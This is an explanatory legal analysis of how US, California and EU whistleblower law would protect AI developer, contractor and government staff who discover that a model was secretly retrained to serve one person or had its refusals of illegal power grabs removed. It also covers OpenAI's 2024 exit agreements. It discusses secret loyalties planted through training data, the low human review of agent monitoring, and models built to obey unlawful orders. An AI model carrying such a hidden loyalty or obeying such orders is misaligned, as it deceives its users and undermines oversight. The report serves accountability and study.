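# Whistleblower protection for AI employees who learn that safeguards were secretly removed

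## What an insider might discover, and what whistleblower law does

Whistleblower law forbids employers to punish people who report wrongdoing at work. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) describes whistleblowers generally as employees who report misconduct or illegal activity by their employers. No single American statute covers all of them. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an essay from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that private-sector employees have no federal protection by default, only statutes for particular trades and subjects, such as one for railway workers and another for people who process and transport food. The technology industry has no statute of its own, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower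 Ombuds. State laws and court rulings provide some of the missing protection.

Someone at an AI company, or in a government unit that runs AI systems, might learn that colleagues have secretly retrained a model to serve one person or faction, or that someone has removed the safeguard that made it refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power. Whether this person could lawfully tell anyone depends on details that have little to do with how serious the discovery is, such as who employs them and whether a document is marked "secret".

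### Safeguards, loyalties and who would know

A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents. Its developer trains it on a huge set of examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers improve. A safeguard is any training, instruction or filter that makes a model refuse certain requests. Familiar safeguards cover weapons and malicious software, but the relevant ones here make a model refuse to help anyone take or keep power illegally, for example by planning the arrest of judges or drafting a pretext for cancelling an election.

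Loyalty retraining is further training that makes a model favour a particular person or group over its users, its published rules or the law. A company could do this openly by announcing that its model defers to the founder, and customers could then go elsewhere. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secret loyalty as one where the model advances a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose, which excludes a slant that a model picked up by accident from its training data. A would-be whistleblower may find intent hard to establish, because strange answers alone do not show whether anyone intended them.

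A missing safeguard is easier to notice, because an employee can ask the model for help it used to refuse and see how it responds. But there may be an innocent explanation, since developers keep versions of their models without refusals to test what the models could do at worst. Releasing such a version to users, or to one powerful user, without the usual approval would be suspicious.

A secret loyalty leaves much less evidence for an outsider to find. Security tools can flag a change to ordinary program code, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that a change made through the training data can leave no obvious trace in the finished system. The best evidence is probably in the training records, which would show what data was used, who approved the run, and which version the public received. Few employees have reason to look at those records, and even fewer would understand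 them.

That group may be shrinking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures on how much research work they now delegate to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agents write more than 90 percent of the code that enters its codebase. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Senior staff still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about agents that pursue goals of their own, and their figures do not measure how many people could spot a secret order from an executive. But it is fair to infer that a retraining that once needed a team of engineers, any of whom might have objected, may come to need one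 person with the authority to instruct the agents.

Anonymity also offers little protection when very few people know the information being reported. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Infosec Guidance*, written for congressional staff who handle such reports, warns that in these cases a whistleblower's "facts are their signature". If four people had access to the training run, the employer has four suspects, however securely the report was sent. The employee therefore has to consider what protection the law would give them once the employer identifies them.

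### Four questions

Every whistleblower statute sets out whom it protects, what they may report, to whom they may report it, and what remedy they have if their employer retaliates. A report that meets the first three conditions is a protected disclosure, which means the law forbids punishing the person who made it. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from AIWI, an organisation that works on whistleblowing in AI, covers these four areas and adds three more: the conduct that the law prohibits, the duty to tell employees about their rights, and the role of a government agency. The guide rightly stresses the agency's role, because protecting whistleblowers achieves little if nobody with the power to act receives their reports.

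Nearly all whistleblower laws cover employees, and the usual dispute is over whether to cover contractors too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, notes that covering contractors increases accountability but requires companies to build more reporting channels. The main federal statute for government employees excludes political appointees and people in significant policy-making positions, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds.

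Many statutes protect only reports of lawbreaking, which is a serious limit in AI because few laws govern the field. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own published safety policy, which may be risky but violate no statute. Some laws also protect warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule. That standard is easier to apply to a physical hazard, such as a leaking tank, than to a language model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how a government-led AI programme might restrain itself, notes that experts disagree widely about how likely AI risks are and when they would arrive, so an employee may struggle to show that a danger is substantial and specific. It cites a suggestion to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure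 would make a catastrophe less likely.

Whistleblowers usually have to show only a reasonable belief, which means they need good grounds but don't have to turn out to be right. An engineer who has seen the training records and an approval that bypassed the normal review has good grounds, but just noticing that the chatbot is oddly polite about the chief executive is probably not enough.

A channel is a recipient to whom a person can report with protection, such as a manager, a regulator, a legislator or sometimes the press. Statutes differ greatly in which channels they cover. Some protect only reports to an inspector general (an internal watchdog in a government agency) or Congress, while others also protect disclosures to the public, at least for certain kinds of information.

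Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, or some other punishment for a report. An employee who proves it can often get the job back, with lost wages and legal fees. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds says that the time for filing a claim ranges from 30 days under one federal law to three years under another, and that some statutes offer a jury trial while others offer only an administrative hearing. It also says that the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act prohibits retaliation but gives victims no way to seek relief. The burden of proof also varies. According to eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published*, European Union law presumes that harm to an employee after a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

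Paul Somers lost his job at Digital Realty, an American company that owns data centres, after telling his managers about what he took to be violations of securities law. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law of 2010. Willamette Law Online's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018) recounts that the Supreme Court ruled against him in 2018 because he had used the wrong channel, telling only his employer and not the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. An older statute, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, does protect internal reports, but Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank*, a law firm's note on the ruling, explains that he had missed its 180-day deadline. With slightly different facts, he would have failed on the remaining two questions. If he had warned of a practice that was dangerous but lawful, he would have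 had no securities violation to report. If he had been an employee's husband who overheard the story at home, most federal law would not have protected him, because it covers only the employment relationship.

Somers reported internally, as most people do. The Court noted that 80 percent of the whistleblowers who had won awards from the Commission had first raised the matter inside their companies.

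### Protection from what

An employee who reports a secret retraining faces three dangers, and a law that protects against one may not protect against the others.

Protection from retaliation lets employees challenge actions against their job, such as dismissal or demotion. It generally does not stop the employer from suing them for defamation or referring them to the police on a pretext. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds lists both as tactics that existing laws do not cover.

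Whistleblowers may also need immunity from lawsuits over the confidential information they disclose. AI companies commonly require staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, contracts that forbid them to share confidential material, and the details of how a company trains a model are often trade secrets. In the U.S. Code, *Theft of trade secrets* (2023) includes a 2016 provision that protects people from civil and criminal liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The provision doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or reports of dangers that break no law, and it doesn't excuse someone who broke into a system to get the material. It also covers only trade-secret law, so an employee could still face a claim for breach of contract. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce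 a nondisclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but, as LawAI notes, the agreement can frighten people into silence well before a case reaches court. The European rule is broader. *Chapter VI Protection Measures* (2020), part of the EU's Whistleblower Directive, removes liability "of any kind" for a report that follows the directive's rules, if the person had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. It too offers no protection if obtaining the information was itself a crime.

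Immunity from prosecution is the rarest of the protections, and for classified material it barely exists in the United States. Giving national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it is a federal crime with a sentence of up to ten years. Government employees who leak may claim some relief from workplace discipline under whistleblower law, the Congressional Research Service notes in a short legal overview, but this does not protect them from prosecution. They also cannot argue at trial that the public needed to know. *The Public Interest Defense* (Thoelecke, 2026), which argues for a change, explains that the Espionage Act, the statute behind most of these cases, treats motive as irrelevant. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* reports that no court has ever acquitted a leaker on the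 ground that the public interest justified the disclosure. The lawful way to disclose classified material is to take it to someone the law authorises to receive it.

### Three invented cases

In the **company case**, a safety engineer works for a large AI developer in California. While comparing two versions of the company's public model, the engineer finds that the released one quietly plays down criticism of the chief executive and puts his interests ahead of the user's. Training records show an extra run that two executives approved outside the normal review. In its published rules for the model, the company promises that the model favours nobody.

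In the **contractor case**, an engineer at a private AI company holds a security clearance and works on a classified contract for a federal agency. The agency's version of the model used to refuse plainly unlawful orders. The engineer sees that a new version obeys them and that the agency requested the change in a work order.

In the **government case**, a superior instructs an official in a government AI unit to retrain a model to obey the head of state regardless of the law. The official is American, and the head of state is the president, except where the report applies another country's law.

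| | Company case | Contractor case | Government case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Private AI developer | Private company, paid by a federal agency | AI unit in the executive branch |
| Job | Safety engineer who assesses serious risks | Engineer with a security clearance | Career civil servant who trains models |
| Evidence held | Training records and test results | Sight of the work order and the altered model; no lawful way to take copies home | The instruction itself; the retraining has not begun |
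| Secrecy | Nothing classified; trade secrets and a nondisclosure agreement | Almost everything classified | Instruction unclassified, though superiors could classify the project |
| Law or public promise broken | A public promise, certainly; a law, perhaps | No public promise; a law, perhaps | The instruction sets the president above the law, but the model has not yet done anything |

The company engineer has the best evidence and the fewest secrecy problems, but the weakest case that the law covers what they report. If no statute forbids a company to train its model to favour its own chief executive, the engineer must find illegality elsewhere, most plausibly in the false promise to customers or investors. The trade-secret immunity also requires a suspected violation of law, so an engineer who has none to report would lack both that immunity and whistleblower protection.

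The contractor's first difficulty is working out which rules apply, because the employer is private but the government imposes the secrecy. Congress extended whistleblower protection to federal contractors in a pilot programme in 2013 and made it permanent in 2016, yet *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* finds it unclear how far existing law would protect people inside a government-led AI project. The agency can also end this engineer's career without a dismissal, by suspending their security clearance. A whistleblower can challenge such a suspension only if it lasts at least a year, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds.

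The official faces a different problem, because obeying would mean taking part. The official's legal protection depends heavily on rank and agency. The main federal statute would not cover a political appointee, and an intelligence officer would come under separate, weaker rules. The choice of channel also matters, because the official's manager and the agency's inspector general both work in the executive branch, which is headed by the president whom the retrained model would obey. Congress is not under the president's command, so it is a more important recipient for this official than for either engineer.

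## The law AI company employees could rely on before 2024

American employers can usually fire staff for any reason the law does not forbid, so whistleblower protections are exceptions to a general rule. Congress has made these exceptions one industry or subject at a time, often after a scandal. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its outside lawyers advised it that the law generally did not stop it from silencing employees who raised concerns. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* (2013) covers forty laws, eleven of them enacted after 1999. Before 2024, AI companies had produced no comparable scandal, and Congress had passed no whistleblower law specifically for their employees.

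An engineer who discovered loyalty retraining therefore had to rely on laws written for other kinds of wrongdoing. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds names two federal statutes that technology workers might use, the Occupational Safety and Health Act and Sarbanes-Oxley. The first covers workplace hazards, so it is little help to an engineer reporting a chatbot that favours the chief executive. Protection under the second depends on whether the company is publicly traded. State law often matters more. LawAI considers a California statute the most important existing protection, because most companies that develop the most capable models are headquartered in the state.

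### California's general statute

The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) forbids retaliation against employees in any industry who report information they have reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. They may report to a government or law enforcement agency, to anyone with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The section also protects testimony to a public body holding an inquiry. The legislature last amended the section in 2023, and that version is still in the 2026 edition of the Labor Code.

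Several details would help the engineer in the company case. The protection applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for a safety engineer. The employer may not punish someone because it suspects they have reported something or are about to. An employee who wins can recover legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, on top of other remedies.

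California's burden of proof also favours employees. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court told courts to use the state's own statutory test instead of a more demanding one borrowed from federal discrimination cases (quoted in the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, 2025). The employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

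An engineer who refused to carry out the retraining would be in a riskier position than one who reported it, because the section protects refusal to take part in an activity that "would result in" a violation, and that wording makes no allowance for a reasonable mistake. Reporting also carries some risk, depending on the recipient. The section does not list individual legislators, so an email to a senator outside any formal inquiry is less clearly protected than a report to the state attorney general.

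The exception for trade secrets is a more serious problem for AI employees. The section does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. Telling a manager who already has access to the training records does not breach confidentiality, but giving those records to an agency might. The engineer could cite the federal immunity for such disclosures, but that immunity removes liability under trade-secret law and does not mention dismissal. It is therefore uncertain how a California court would reconcile the immunity with the exception.

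Section 1102.5 also protects only reports of legal violations. LawAI imagines a company whose tests show that users could, with a little effort, get a model to help them make biological weapons. If the company releases the model anyway, an employee who tells the government has no protection under the section unless the release broke a law. Judges in many states have filled part of this gap by forbidding dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy. But even with a lawyer's help, a whistleblower can seldom predict whether a court will find such a policy.

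### Reports of fraud

The whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley, codified in the U.S. Code as *Civil action to protect against retaliation in fraud cases*, covers companies with publicly registered securities and subsidiaries whose finances appear in the parent's accounts. It protects employees who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, or violations of any federal law on shareholder fraud. They may report to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or internal investigator.

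Before 2024, engineers at Google and Meta could have relied on this section of the law because their employers were listed companies, but engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic could not because both were privately held.

The Dodd-Frank Act also applies to private employers. They too sell shares, to investment funds and often to their own staff, and lying to those buyers can be securities fraud. An employee can sue directly in federal court and usually has six years to do it, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Digital Realty v. Somers*, while Sarbanes-Oxley requires a complaint to the Department of Labor within 180 days. Dodd-Frank also doubles the back pay. But it protects only people who have reported to the SEC, which is why Somers lost. An employee of a private AI company who took the most natural first step, telling a manager, therefore had no protection under either act.

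The SEC also pays for useful information. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* in the legal publication Lawfare, put the total at more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since 2012. The programme has become less dependable. The SEC made no awards in the first three months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to Jacobin's *Trump's SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026), a hostile account of the current leadership. It did make a large award in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). That tip concerned a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units. The company engineer would have to allege something fairly close to this.

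### Contracts that silence employees

A confidentiality agreement can deter a report even when a statute protects it. The SEC addressed this in 2011 with Rule 21F-17, whose current text is in the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* (2026). The rule bars "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against that person, except for certain agreements that protect lawyers' work for their clients.

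The SEC has read the rule broadly. The shoe retailer Foot Locker had about 148 departing employees sign agreements that expressly allowed them to report to the government but made them give up any financial award for doing so. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) found a violation because the clause removed an incentive to report, although the regulator knew of no case in which the company had enforced the clause or an employee had kept quiet because of it. Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) reports that this was the first such case under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins. The SEC has therefore continued to enforce the rule under new leadership that has otherwise been unenthusiastic about whistleblower awards.

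Rule 21F-17 also applies to private companies. The SEC (2023) announced a $225,000 penalty against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, for a similar waiver. Critics have argued that the SEC exceeded its authority by applying the rule to any "person", when the statute behind it is narrower. A federal court in New York rejected that argument, as the National Law Review's *Still more whether SEC exceeded its authority adopting Rule 21F-17* notes. The rule later became the basis of a complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements.

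Rule 21F-17 would bar the company from using a nondisclosure agreement to stop the engineer from telling the SEC that investors were misled. It would not cover a report to a consumer protection agency, a legislator or an AI safety institute, or a report to the SEC about a danger unconnected with securities. The rule leaves enforcement to the SEC, which can fine the company, but a fine would not get a fired engineer their job back.

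Labour law also restricts gag clauses. The California Labor Code's *Section 232.5* (2026) forbids employers to make staff keep quiet about working conditions or to punish them for discussing them. Unlike the whistleblower statutes, it has no list of approved recipients, so an employee may talk to a journalist as well as an inspector. The federal National Labor Relations Act protects employees, but not supervisors, who act together over pay and conditions. These laws might protect an engineer who describes pressure to skip a safety review or threats against colleagues who objected. But how a company trains its model is a fact about its product rather than its working conditions, and Section 232.5 does not permit employees to disclose trade secrets or other proprietary information.

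### Taking trade secrets to an official or a lawyer

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 created the immunity from trade-secret claims, which is now section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter. For example, suppose the company engineer wants to show someone the records of the extra training run.

The records and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are probably trade secrets, which LawAI defines as information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret and that has economic value because it is secret. The mere fact that a model has a secret loyalty less clearly qualifies, since the company hides it mainly to avoid embarrassment, but a cautious engineer would assume that it does.

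The engineer has no civil or criminal liability under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing the material in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer may reach the official "directly or indirectly", so a lawyer can pass the material on.

Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees. Anyone who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, if they file the documents under seal and reveal the secret only under a court order. Any employer agreement that governs confidential information must mention the immunity or refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. An employer can still sue an employee it did not notify, but it cannot recover punitive damages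 or legal fees from that employee under the federal act.

The immunity depends on a suspected violation of law, but the engineer's suspicion does not have to turn out to be right. The immunity should also cover a confidential meeting with a lawyer to find out whether the retraining was illegal, since it extends to investigating a suspicion as well as reporting it. It would be hard to apply to an engineer who believes the retraining is lawful and wants to warn the government purely because it is dangerous.

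That engineer would probably not be committing a crime. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison, but the offence requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and a person who warns a regulator normally has no such intent. A civil suit is the more realistic threat, because the company could sue for misuse of a trade secret without proving any intent to profit.

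Copying files creates a separate risk, because the immunity covers disclosing a secret, not obtaining it unlawfully. An engineer who read the training records as part of their job is in a much better position than one who used a colleague's password to get them. Sending the logs to a personal account may break company rules even if the engineer was entitled to read them. Taking the weights would be worse, because they are among the company's most valuable assets and, if leaked, could reach a competitor or a hostile state. An engineer is probably safer noting the date of the run, who approved it and where the records are, and letting investigators demand the files.

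The engineer could also limit the disclosure to what the public can already observe. Anyone with access to the released model can test how it answers questions about the chief executive, so those answers are not secret. Unlike the training records, though, the answers would not show that anyone intended the result.

### Whether loyalty retraining is illegal

Section 1102.5, the two federal fraud statutes and the trade-secret immunity all require a violation of law, or at least a plausible suspicion of one. None of them makes it unlawful to train a model to favour its maker's chief executive, so the engineer has to find a violation of some other law.

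Consumer deception is the best candidate. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and California's Unfair Competition Law has a similar ban. Under the federal act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, and the regulator does not have to prove intent. In the company case, the released model breaks the promise in the company's published rules. The company could answer that the rules describe an aspiration, or that customers who use the model to write software do not care what it says about the chief executive. The second answer would be less convincing if the customers were newspapers, or rival businesses asking the model for advice.

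Both acts are statutes, so a reasonable belief that the company violated either one satisfies Section 1102.5. But consumer deception is not on the Sarbanes-Oxley list, so the engineer would have to describe the same facts as fraud to use Sarbanes-Oxley.

Wire fraud, which is on the list, means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Customers paid for a model that the company had described falsely, and in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld fraud convictions of contractors who had lied to win work, without requiring proof that they meant to cause a financial loss. It is difficult to show that the executives lied to get the customers' money. If they wanted influence or flattery, and would have sold just as many subscriptions with an honest model, the argument is weak. It would be stronger if a large customer had asked about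 neutrality before signing and the company had given a false assurance.

A claim that the company misled investors depends on what it told them. If it raised money while stating that every training run goes through an independent review, and two executives had secretly bypassed that review, the statement was false. The statement must also have been important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. That is plausible if the company sells its models to governments and banks, which might leave if they learned that a model had a secret loyalty. It is much less plausible if the retraining only slightly changed answers about one person.

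An executive who alters the company's product to serve himself may also breach his duty of loyalty to the company, and shareholders could sue him for it. But an employee's report that alleged only this breach might be unprotected, because Section 1102.5 covers violations of statutes and regulations, and the duty of loyalty comes largely from court rulings.

A hypothetical case from Bullock and Arnold gives reason to be cautious about all these arguments. A company's tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get around, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. Even with that false statement, Bullock and Arnold consider it "highly uncertain" that the company broke the law, and they doubt that an employee fired for telling the government would have any legal recourse. They add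 that a prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that fits the facts after a disaster, but that this does not help an employee who has to decide beforehand whether to report.

The company engineer's position is somewhat better than that of the employee they describe, because the false promise concerns what customers are buying and California requires only reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. But no careful lawyer could promise the engineer protection. The result also depends heavily on the company having made a promise. If it had published no rules for its model, or had quietly deleted the relevant line before the release, most of the case for deception would disappear, since silence alone is usually not fraud. Employees of a company that promises little about its models can therefore safely report less.

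Removing a safeguard is even harder to fit into these laws. A developer that trains away a model's refusal to help plan an illegal seizure of power does not commit a crime by doing that alone. Criminal conspiracy requires an agreement to commit an offence, and the federal crime of seditious conspiracy requires a plan to use force. An employee who saw only the altered model would rarely have evidence of such an agreement or plan. If the developer had publicly promised to keep the safeguard, however, the employee could again argue that the developer was deceptive.

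### When the company is publicly traded

The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. The listing brings its employees under Sarbanes-Oxley. The biggest change is that federal law now protects internal reports. If the company engineer worked at Anthropic and told a supervisor or the compliance office about the extra run, the report would be protected as long as the engineer reasonably believed it revealed one of the listed kinds of fraud. A report to a member of Congress would be protected on the same terms, a protection that is less clear under California law.

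A listed company also makes many more statements that could turn out to be false. It publishes regular reports on its business and risks, and SEC rules govern their contents. An engineer who could point to a passage in those reports about how the company controls its training runs would have a more definite violation to report than one who had only a web page of principles. But Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect a warning that a model is dangerous, or that it serves the chief executive, unless the facts also suggest fraud or a breach of securities rules. There is some dispute about whether fraud on customers is enough. The statute lists wire fraud without mentioning shareholders, but employers have argued that the words about shareholder fraud at the end of the list limit everything before them.

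Under the U.S. Code, an employee who wins can return to the job with the same seniority and recover lost pay with interest, plus legal costs. The company cannot make employees give up these rights in a contract or force such a dispute into private arbitration. The employee must first file a complaint with the Department of Labor within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it. If the department has not decided within 180 days of the filing, the employee can usually take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. Dodd-Frank offers a longer deadline and double back pay, but only to employees who reported to the SEC before the company retaliated.

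### Going to the press

Section 1102.5 and Sarbanes-Oxley do not include journalists among the recipients of protected reports, Dodd-Frank requires a report to the SEC, and the trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures to officials, to lawyers or in sealed court filings. These laws therefore usually do not protect an employee who takes a story to a newspaper, even if the story is true and reveals a crime.

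Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann tested this rule after Boeing dismissed them in 2007. They audited the computer controls behind the company's financial reporting. Before their dismissal, both complained to managers about the role of outside contractors in the audits and about software they believed let unauthorised people alter the results. They later spoke to a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* and sent her internal emails. Boeing monitored their work computers and traced the leak to them.

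In court the two men relied on a phrase in Sarbanes-Oxley that protects employees who "cause information to be provided" to the authorities. They argued that a newspaper article may well lead Congress or a regulator to act. The federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal courts in California disagreed. Judge Silverman (2011), writing for the court in *Tides v. The Boeing Co*, reasoned that this reading would protect almost any disclosure to anyone and make the law's list of recipients meaningless. Congress had chosen recipients with the authority to act on a report. When Congress wanted to protect more disclosures, it did so explicitly, as in the law for federal employees, which protects "any disclosure" of certain wrongdoing and which courts have applied to leaks to the press.

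Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who argued on the auditors' side for the National Whistleblowers Center, called the result illogical. The Whistleblowers Blog's *Ninth Circuit denies protection for going to the media* reports his objection that insiders may discuss a fraud among themselves but can lose their jobs for alerting investors or the media. The objection has some force for AI, where an official who receives a report may lack both the expertise to understand it and the power to intervene. LawAI, however, warns that broad protection for public disclosures could help criminals or foreign governments copy a dangerous capability. That concern is weaker for loyalty retraining, since the public could learn that a model secretly favours someone without learning how to build such a model.

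Some employees go to the press regardless. In 2018, Christopher Wylie revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes him as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement, and notes that federal inquiries followed. An employee who has already reported through a protected channel takes much the same risk by going to a newspaper afterwards. The Boeing auditors had complained to their managers first, but their dismissal letters cited the release of company information, and the court held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect that release.

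## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right-to-warn letter, 2024

In the spring of 2024, almost nobody who had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was criticising it in public, even though a company cannot dismiss someone who has already resigned. Piper (2024) explained why in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an article for the news site Vox. OpenAI had departing staff sign a promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The company withdrew the threat within a week. Less than three weeks after the article, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked for much broader protection, which they called a right to warn.

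### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff largely in units, which entitled them to a share of future profits. The company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a holding company for OpenAI's equity, set the rules for these units. A quarter of an employee's units normally vested after a year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Vested equity is equity that the employee has finished earning. A second Vox article, on May 22, explained that technology workers tend to assume an employer can't take back vested equity, just as it can't take back last year's salary.

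Under the Aestas agreement, people who left OpenAI had 60 days to sign a "general release of claims", or the company would cancel all their units and could demand the return of money it had already paid out on them. Many employers ask departing employees to sign such a release, which gives up the right to sue over past events. But the agreement also said that the release had to be in a form acceptable to the company, so employees could not know when they joined what they would have to sign when they left.

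The release contained much more than a promise not to sue. In a version that OpenAI (2024) sent to one departing employee, and that Vox published, the employee agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way calculated to harm its reputation. This nondisparagement clause has no end date and no exception for true statements. It also covers OpenAI's officers, directors and investors. If the company engineer from the first section had signed it, a public statement that the model favoured the chief executive could have breached it as criticism of both the product and the chief executive.

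The employee also promises to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. If a relative repeats the terms, the employee is liable. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a violation. The published wording covers the terms and the money but does not expressly mention the agreement's existence. This makes little practical difference, because anyone who explains that they may not criticise OpenAI has revealed one of the terms. Because of this secrecy, job applicants could not learn what they would later have to sign, and the public could not tell whether former employees were quiet because they were content or because they were afraid.

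Departing employees who signed could still lose their equity. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover the units and its legal costs. Most disputes would go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, who would normally order the loser to pay the winner's fees. In the release, employees also gave up existing claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed. An engineer forced out for reporting a secret retraining might therefore have had to give up a lawsuit to keep the equity.

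The agreement still let the employee give information to any state or federal agency and take part in its investigations, but the employee waived any money that might result. If a court or agency ordered the employee to speak, the employee had to tell OpenAI's human resources department promptly. Another paragraph forbade the employee to disclose "proprietary information", which included the company's policies, practices and staffing, without written consent from the chief operating officer. A lawyer would probably conclude that the permission to talk to agencies overrode this ban, but an anxious engineer reading the document alone might not.

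Few departing employees had time to find a lawyer, because the release became void if they did not sign it within seven days, although the Aestas agreement allowed 60. Vox saw emails in which former staff asked for another week or two. A company representative told one of them that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

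When one former employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent new papers that replaced the threat to cancel his units with a threat to exclude him from future tender offers if he did not sign. OpenAI's equity did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff relied on these occasional sales to turn their units into money. Under the Aestas agreement, the holding company's manager, an OpenAI entity, decided when the sales took place, at what price, and who could participate, and nobody could transfer units without consent. A person excluded from every sale would still own the units but might never be able to sell them.

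Vox also reported that the company could reduce to zero the holdings of any employee it dismissed. The provision's wording is somewhat narrower, allowing cancellation after certain removals, including when there is "Cause" or when the company decides in good faith that someone's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. That is still a wide power over a critic, since a credible public statement that a company's model has a secret loyalty would hurt the company.

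### Why doubtful terms kept people quiet

OpenAI abandoned the main terms before any court ruled on them, but several looked legally weak. A contract normally binds people only if each side gives the other something. In return for signing the release, employees could keep equity that had already vested. If that equity was already theirs, OpenAI gave them nothing in exchange for lifelong silence.

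OpenAI's best answer would have been that everyone who accepted the units had done so on the condition that they sign a release later, and that keeping them was therefore a real benefit. That argument might have worked for the promise not to sue, but it is much less convincing for the nondisparagement clause, because the Aestas agreement describes a release of claims and does not mention criticism. A judge could easily have found that OpenAI had read an ordinary legal phrase too broadly, to cover a demand that nobody had accepted. The seven-day deadline had a similar problem, because the Aestas agreement still gave an employee who missed it more than seven weeks to deliver a release.

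Some terms also conflicted with statutes and regulations. The waiver of money from government investigations was hard to reconcile with Rule 21F-17, the SEC's ban on impeding whistleblowers. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the main federal labour law, had ruled that an employer could break that law merely by offering ordinary staff a severance agreement with broad nondisparagement and secrecy terms. OpenAI's release acknowledged the labour law by excluding any rights that employees "cannot" waive by agreement. This wording may have helped OpenAI defend the contract, but it was little use to employees who didn't already know which rights those were.

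Suppose that a former employee holds $2 million in vested units and a good lawyer puts the chance of OpenAI recovering them at only 10 percent. Giving one critical interview then has an expected cost of $200,000, before any legal fees, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. Most equity holders would keep quiet at those odds, including many who thought the clause was probably void, and they could not find out that colleagues had made the same calculation.

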